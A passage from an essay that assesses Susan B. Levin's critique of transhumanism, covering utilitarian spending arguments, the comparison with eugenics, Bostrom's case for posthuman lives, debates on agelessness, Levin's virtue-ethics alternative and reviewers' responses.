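| Schools and clean water | 90% | 1 million | 900,000 |
| Enhancement with a large benefit | 1% | 50 million | 500,000 |
| Enhancement with a vast benefit | 1% | 1 billion | 10 million |
| The same vast benefit, but a remote chance | 0.001% | 1 billion | 10,000 |

Levin's argument works in the second and fourth rows but fails in the third. Transhumanists can reply that the third row describes the realistic case. Bostrom calls the potential gains from genetic enhancement "enormous", and he imagines beings who live in full vigour for thousands of years. If many such lives are at stake, even a small chance of bringing them about might be worth a great deal of money.

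This reply is powerful, but the same reasoning could also justify absurd choices. Bostrom himself described the problem in a short 2009 paper, "Pascal's Mugging". An unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomical amount of happiness in exchange for a wallet. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look rational. The same reasoning applies to vast losses. Bostrom accepts that misuse of future technologies could lead to extinction, and a 1% chance of losing a billion units would cancel the entire gain in the third row.

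I would add, if the budget were real, that the relevant figure is how much the extra money raises the chance of success.

 

That figure could be far below 1% if ordinary medical research might achieve the same result anyway. Nobody has reliable numbers for any of this. Levin's argument defeats the claim that utilitarians have an obvious duty to fund radical enhancement, but it cannot show that they must reject it.

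### The comparison with eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of humanity through selective breeding. Levin thinks that transhumanists make their denials of any connection too easy by concentrating on the Nazis. She compares them instead with earlier British and American eugenicists, including the geneticist Hermann Muller and the biologists Julian Huxley and J. B. S. Haldane. She finds six shared ideas:

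| Shared idea | Eugenicists | Transhumanists |
|---|---|---|
| People should take over from natural selection | Galton: people may do "providently, quickly, and kindly" what nature does blindly | Stock: "conscious design" should govern evolution |
| Reason and cooperation should increase | Muller: humanity needs genetic advances in intelligence and sympathy | Bostrom on intellect; Persson and Savulescu on altruism |
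| Harmful passions should go | Haldane: treat "perverted instincts by physiology rather than prison" | Savulescu: a hot temper can lead to life in prison |
| Public health is a model | The American Public Health Association's 1934 meeting included a eugenics exhibition | Persson and Savulescu: moral bioenhancement resembles fluoride |
| Overall welfare comes first | Muller: increase "the sum total of the happiness of humanity" | Savulescu: it is "irrational to sub-maximise" |
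| Politics must change too | Huxley: remodel society so that individual success serves communal welfare | Persson and Savulescu: a "global(ly responsible) liberalism" |

Haldane thought that our descendants might surpass us by more than we surpass worms or jellyfish, and Stock later made nearly the same comparison, also with worms. Transhumanism also shares its name with a new religion for the future that Huxley sketched in February 1951, as Dunér (2025) describes in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*. She notes that today's transhumanists seldom discuss Huxley at length, and that historians dispute his place in the movement's history.

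American eugenicists also had sterilization laws, in six states in 1911 and in 24 by the end of the 1920s. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. Germany's 1933 sterilization law deliberately followed American examples. Levin is right that leaving out this history makes eugenics look more foreign than it was. Bostrom mentions some of it, however, when he condemns the "semi-coercive" sterilization of mentally impaired people as well as the crimes of the Nazis.

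It is unclear what transhumanism's likeness to eugenics proves if nobody is coercing anyone. Several of the shared ideas are too general to prove much. Most supporters of public schools, for example, also want people to be more rational and cooperative. Muller, Huxley and Haldane, the eugenicists who most resemble transhumanists, are also poor representatives of the people who passed the sterilization laws. In 1939 all three signed a manifesto stating that nobody could validly compare people's genetic worth until society gave everyone roughly equal opportunities.

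But their example also makes the transhumanists' usual defence, that enhancement would be voluntary, less convincing. British eugenicists mostly favoured voluntary measures, and Muller hoped that women would choose to be inseminated with the sperm of outstanding men. So a voluntary programme can still be eugenics, and it can still be mistaken if its supporters are too confident about heredity or about which lives are best. The comparison gives good reason to look for these faults in transhumanism. But the worst wrongs of the past were coercive, and the comparison does not establish that transhumanists would repeat them. For that, Levin has to rely on her argument about autonomy.

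Parents can already buy a modest version of what Savulescu and Kahane recommend. In August 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that two American companies were publicly offering to predict the IQ of embryos from their DNA, to help couples using IVF choose among them. Nucleus Genomics charged about $6,000 and Herasight up to $50,000. The likely gains are small. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the top-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points compared with an average one, with wide uncertainty for any particular child. Better genetic predictors could raise that figure, but selection is limited to the variation among a couple's own embryos, so it is a long way from producing posthumans.

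These companies sell to private customers, and no law requires anyone to buy. This looks more like what the historian Daniel Kevles predicted than like the state mandates Levin fears. Kevles expected that if eugenics returned, it would be through consumer demand and the encouragement of the biotechnology industry. Levin criticizes him for missing the political danger.

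## What makes a life good, and does Levin's answer persuade reviewers?

Levin would object to enhancement even if it were safe and never forced on anyone, because she thinks people have no good reason to want a posthuman life. Bostrom tries to give such reasons in two works he first circulated around 2006, a philosophical paper and a fictional letter.

### Bostrom's case

In "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", Bostrom sets aside feasibility, cost and effects on society. He asks only whether posthuman lives could be good, and whether becoming posthuman could be good for the people who did it.

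Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one of three central capacities, healthspan, cognition or emotion, that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. A person with an ordinary mind who stayed vigorous for 300 years would therefore qualify. Bostrom claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people could benefit from some way of becoming posthuman. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched.

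Bostrom's main argument starts from what people already value. They buy cars with air bags, see doctors and demand higher pay for dangerous work, so they seem to want more healthy life. But in a survey he cites, only 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or older. Yet 64% of them said that living to 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suspects that people answer the first question with whatever sounds wise.

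He puts more trust in the old, because they know what is at stake. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health. If most healthy 90-year-olds would like another healthy year, a 30-year-old is in a poor position to say that 90 years are enough.

Bostrom argues similarly about cognition. Gifted musicians seem at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music, which suggests that further gains stay valuable as ability rises. It would be odd if they stopped being valuable exactly at the current human maximum. This half of the argument is weaker, because Bostrom bases it on anecdote and personal observation, and he admits that gifted people may have cared more about music from the start.

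He also compares humanity to a tribe that has never left its narrow valley. The land outside is so large that it probably contains something valuable, and likewise the range of possible posthuman lives is so large that it probably contains some very good ones. That seems fair, but a larger range also contains more terrible lives, and knowing that the range is large doesn't help anyone find the good ones.

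Bostrom uses the comparison with growing up to answer a different worry, that the person who chose enhancement would not survive it. If an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs turned into Joseph Haydn, he would lose his memories and personality, and might not benefit from the change. Bostrom replies that adults differ enormously from the infants they were. If identity survives growing up, it could survive a similarly gradual change into a posthuman. If it does not, losing it cannot be so bad, since nobody pities children for growing up.

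In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) imagines a possible future self writing to a present-day human. The future self asks the human to defeat ageing and other causes of death, expand the mind, and raise well-being. The tone is far more rapturous than the paper's. The future self has read all of humanity's libraries "in the blink of an eye" and calls the human body a "deathtrap".

### More of what, and for what?

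Levin complains that transhumanists always want more of a prized ability, and she repeated this to Ebbets, but the complaint is unfair to Bostrom's paper. Bostrom compares capacities to money, which normally improves a life but can get its owner robbed and murdered. He even says it is not obvious how much forgetting is best.

Levin has a better case against the letter. Its writer first says that the soul needs more than seven decades to mature, and soon adds that any death before the heat death of the universe is premature "if your life is good". Levin points out that the writer wants a longer life in the first remark and the longest possible one in the second. But Bostrom limits the second claim to good lives, and in the paper he treats a long healthspan as an option that a person could stop using at any time.

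Levin's second complaint is that transhumanists do not defend any ends that greater abilities would serve. Bostrom deliberately avoids choosing between theories of value, and invites readers to test his claims against whichever they prefer. His imagined posthuman plays the saxophone, campaigns for political prisoners and later works to reduce the suffering of wild animals, but Bostrom offers these as illustrations and does not argue for them.

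This is probably enough to support Bostrom's own claims, since people can reasonably want good health before they have decided what life is for. But someone who wants a society to put radical enhancement first needs more, because ranking one project above all others requires some view of what matters most.

Bostrom (2024) has since returned to the question in *Deep Utopia*, where he supposes that superintelligent machines have made human labour obsolete and considers what would then give life meaning. He introduces the book by asking what a greyhound would do if it caught the mechanical lure, a question Levin could have put to transhumanists.

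Levin also says that transhumanists see no intrinsic value in being human and think that nobody has yet lived a flourishing life. Bostrom's paper contradicts this. His example of a life worth having is an 80-year human life full of joy, creativity, friendship and love. He assumes that humans and posthumans would have equal moral status, and he thinks a posthuman might still count as human. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) had already argued for a kind of dignity that humans and posthumans could share.

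The letter is more mixed. Near the end the writer calls human life at its best "wonderful", but earlier he describes commuters as "sleepwalkers" and routine as "soot" that settles on every good moment. Levin is right that these descriptions show contempt for ordinary life. But a person can think human lives could be much better without thinking they are worthless now.

Her objection to the comparison with growing up is stronger. A tulip grows from a tulip seed by a process built into the seed, whereas engineers would have to make posthumans. Human development also includes growing old, which posthumans would escape. So when the letter's writer claims to follow from present humans "like the flower that follows the seed", an artificial change is made to look like the fulfilment of a natural one. Sorgner, who calls his own view a weak form of transhumanism, likewise compares humanity to a teenager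 taking charge of its development, and concedes that the analogy has limited scope. The objection does less damage to Bostrom's paper, which uses the comparison mainly to make a point about identity that doesn't depend on whether a change is natural.

### Would it be better not to age?

In *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better*, Levin (2024) turns from posthumans in general to the most popular transhumanist goal, stopping biological ageing. She grants for the sake of argument that science could do this, but argues that nobody can establish that an ageless life would be better or worse. She also rejects the confidence of Hans Jonas and Leon Kass, two well-known opponents of the idea who call mortality a blessing.

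Her argument about public policy draws on Kant, as her broader argument against trusting reason to design posthumans did:

1. People can know only what they could possibly experience, and they experience everything, including themselves, in time.

2. They can understand their own existence only as having a finite duration.

3. An ageless existence would have no such limit, so they cannot really grasp it. They can only say what it is not.

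4. They cannot rationally judge that something they cannot grasp would be better than what they have.

5. A society should not commit scarce public money to agelessness without a rational basis for thinking it would be better.

Step 3 is the weak point. Levin acknowledges that an ageless person could still die in an accident, but then uses "ageless" and "immortal" interchangeably. Suppose ageless people had a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year. They would live 1,000 years on average, and half would be dead after about 700, so their lives would be very long but would still end.

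Levin accepts that people can make sense of an average lifespan of 90 years. She would need to explain why they could not make sense of one of 200 or 1,000, and Kant does not seem to provide a cut-off. Her argument does succeed against Aubrey de Grey's promise of "literally perpetual youth".

Levin applies the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience to individual choices. Such an experience teaches people something they could not have known beforehand and may also change what they care about. Paul's standard example is having a first child. Levin concludes that nobody could prudently choose agelessness, because nobody can know what it would be like or what they would want afterwards.

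This argument does not depend on infinity, so it is harder to dismiss. But people choose to have children, and few would call all of them irrational. Growing old may also be transformative for someone who is 30, although a 30-year-old can ask old people about it. Paul herself allows that a person may choose a new experience to discover what it is like.

In her other 2024 article, Levin uses Simone de Beauvoir's novel *All Men Are Mortal* to illustrate what could go wrong. Fosca, an ambitious ruler, takes a potion that makes him immortal. Over the centuries he loses the ability to cherish anyone as an individual, and his victories come to nothing. He cannot be brave, because he cannot risk his life. Levin admits that the novel is a fantasy, but thinks it shows how closely people's commitments depend on their vulnerability.

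Fosca, however, cannot die. An ageless person could still die rescuing a child from a fire, and would give up far more years than anyone can today. If anything, such a person might become too cautious, which is a different danger from Fosca's.

García-Barranquero and Llorca Albareda (2024), in *An ageless body does not imply transhumanism*, replied to Levin in three steps. First, a person with an ageless body need not be posthuman or have a radically different sense of time, so people can discuss agelessness rationally. Second, the good things about growing older come from chronological ageing (the passing of years), not biological ageing (the body's decline). Third, biological ageing is bad, and people may need biotechnology to achieve "internal transcendence", the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's term for becoming better within the bounds of human life. Levin had used the term for what people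 should pursue instead of agelessness.

The first step is partly a matter of definition. García-Barranquero and Alonso Fernández (2025) separate transhumanism, which they think disregards the body and aims to transcend the human condition, from gradual enhancement within current human limits. But someone whose body never aged would eventually far exceed those limits, and Bostrom would call that person posthuman even if nothing else about them had changed. The point about time matters more, and it seems right.

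The second step is too sweeping. In *When biological ageing is desirable?*, Räsänen objects to the same claim in a related paper by García-Barranquero and colleagues, arguing that biological ageing sometimes has desirable aspects. For instance, some women are glad when their periods stop. That would not make ageing good overall, but it does mean that its benefits don't all come from having lived more years.

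Levin defended her position in the same issue of *Theoretical Medicine and Bioethics*, in a reply whose title begins "Reaffirming the Irrationality". According to Smith College's *Professor Susan B. Levin Publishes New Research* (2025), she explores in both pieces why the quest for agelessness is irrational and detrimental to human flourishing. She had already objected to the second step in her original article, where she argues that people cannot subtract ageing from their lives as though it were a "self-contained compartment", because their sense of which projects and people matter is tied to ageing.

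That is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain that agelessness would be bliss, but a weaker reason not to pursue it, because people often act sensibly without being confident of the result. Levin also refuses to say that an ageless life would be worse, so she has little to weigh against the known harms of ageing. Her case is strongest against spending large public sums on agelessness ahead of everything else.

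### Virtue for modern Americans

Levin wanted her book to offer more than criticism, so in the last chapter she proposes an alternative based on virtue ethics, which she thinks Americans can adapt to their own democracy.

Levin later clarifies the idea by distinguishing two kinds of perfectionism. In the first, which she traces to Aristotle, people develop their human capacities and particular gifts over a whole life. In the second, they pursue ever higher scores, such as followers and "likes", or try to be free of every flaw. She thinks transhumanists have taken the second kind to an extreme. Aristotle noticed that young people can excel at mathematics but not at practical wisdom, which takes decades of experience. A person may therefore improve in an important way while becoming slower and weaker.

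Bostrom's letter-writer also says that maturity takes a long time. If wisdom takes 50 years to acquire, a virtue ethicist has some reason to want more healthy years in which to use it.

Levin does not adopt Aristotle's politics. Martinelli quotes her as calling his view of who could be fully virtuous "much too narrow", since it covered only adult male citizens. Her model for a democratic version is Martin Luther King Jr., who appealed to America's founding ideals while fighting its injustices. In her summary for the American Philosophical Association, she says King's work illustrates how virtues, with their content and scope adjusted, could guide improvements in personal life, relationships and politics. Qualities such as tenacity would support these virtues, though tenacity is not itself a virtue, presumably because bad people can have it too.

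Education is central to this plan. According to Singh, Levin wants early schooling to "help motivate children toward civic concern". She would fund schools and clean air and water instead of enhancement, and her later work adds housing and other social conditions that affect health. She wants medicine to increase healthy life expectancy.

Levin's answer rules out government funding for a targeted programme to create posthumans, but it leaves many smaller policy questions open. These include whether a regulator should license a drug that slows ageing by ten years, whether clinics may sell embryo tests for IQ, and how a government should divide its budget between schools, water and research on dementia. On embryo tests, a virtue ethicist would ask what a wise and generous parent would do, but such parents may disagree, and a liberal state needs some reason to stop the ones who say yes.

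The spending proposals also do not depend on virtue ethics. A utilitarian could support every one of them, and would have a method, however crude, for comparing their benefits. Virtue ethics adds an account of why people should care about more than how great their abilities are, and a reason to value civic education for the character it forms.

Levin has since applied the same tradition to machines. Smith College lists her chapter "Why Machines Cannot Instantiate Virtue Ethics" in *Phenomenology & Posthumanism(s)* (2026), edited by Allen Porter. Her discussion of Fosca suggests one possible argument for the conclusion stated in the title. There she follows Aristotle in treating the moral virtues as excellences of human emotion and desire, which would mean that anything without such emotion and desire cannot have those virtues.

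### What the reviewers thought

Reviewers mostly admire Levin's attack on transhumanism. They disagree about what she offers in its place.

Landry finds Levin's return to the Greeks compelling but incomplete. Levin draws heavily on Alasdair MacIntyre, a modern virtue ethicist who held that shared practices and communities give the virtues their content. She does not discuss his later book *Dependent Rational Animals*, in which he accepted that an account of the virtues also needs a theory of human nature. Landry thinks Levin missed an opportunity, because she spends the first part of her own book refuting the transhumanists' picture of human nature and could have ended by contrasting it with a better one. The criticism is fair. MacIntyre's book is largely about human vulnerability and dependence, and Levin's 2024 articles on vulnerability partly fill the gap.

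Singh has two main objections to Levin's alternative. The first is that it suits only liberal democracies, while values in Asia, Africa or the Arab world may legitimately differ, and exporting it could cause friction. The second is that it would take generations to work, even if all went well. The first objection is somewhat hard on Levin, who adapts virtue ethics to America and does not propose to impose the result elsewhere. But transhumanists make proposals for the whole species, so an American answer can meet only part of the challenge. The second objection also applies to transhumanism, since posthumans are not imminent either, but it matters more if Persson and Savulescu are right that catastrophe may come before moral education can work.

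Singh also thinks that Levin's view comes close to that of the defenders of a fixed human nature, whom Levin rejects in her first chapter. Levin can probably avoid this, because she can hold that people flourish by developing certain capacities without holding that nobody may ever alter them. But she then needs a further argument against altering them, and virtue ethics alone does not provide one.

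Martinelli, by contrast, thinks the chapter is too American, with its discussion of King and of how primary schools should present American culture, and that it may mean little to readers elsewhere. He finds the approach promising, but says that these passages weaken it as a philosophical alternative and that, as a researcher, he might skip the chapter. That seems too harsh, because a virtue ethicist has to describe actual people and institutions at some point, and King is a better test of the theory than an imaginary sage. But the example of one admirable American cannot show how Levin's theory would work in Japan or Nigeria.

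All three still think the book is worth reading. Landry recommends it for its detailed arguments and for offering an alternative. Martinelli calls it well informed and well structured. Singh finds the conclusion "preachy" and jokes that reading the dense quotations takes an almost "posthuman" effort. But Singh also thinks that Levin raises compelling issues and that scholars of philosophy and literature should benefit from the book.

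*Resisting Transhumanist Fantasies* (2022), in the *Hastings Center Report*, a leading bioethics journal, is the most favorable review. In the passage that Smith College quotes on Levin's faculty page, the reviewer calls the book "a comprehensive takedown of the transhumanist project" and accepts both parts of its argument: that the enhancements are unlikely to work as transhumanists imagine, and that if they did, people might lose the values and capabilities "that make humanity worth saving".
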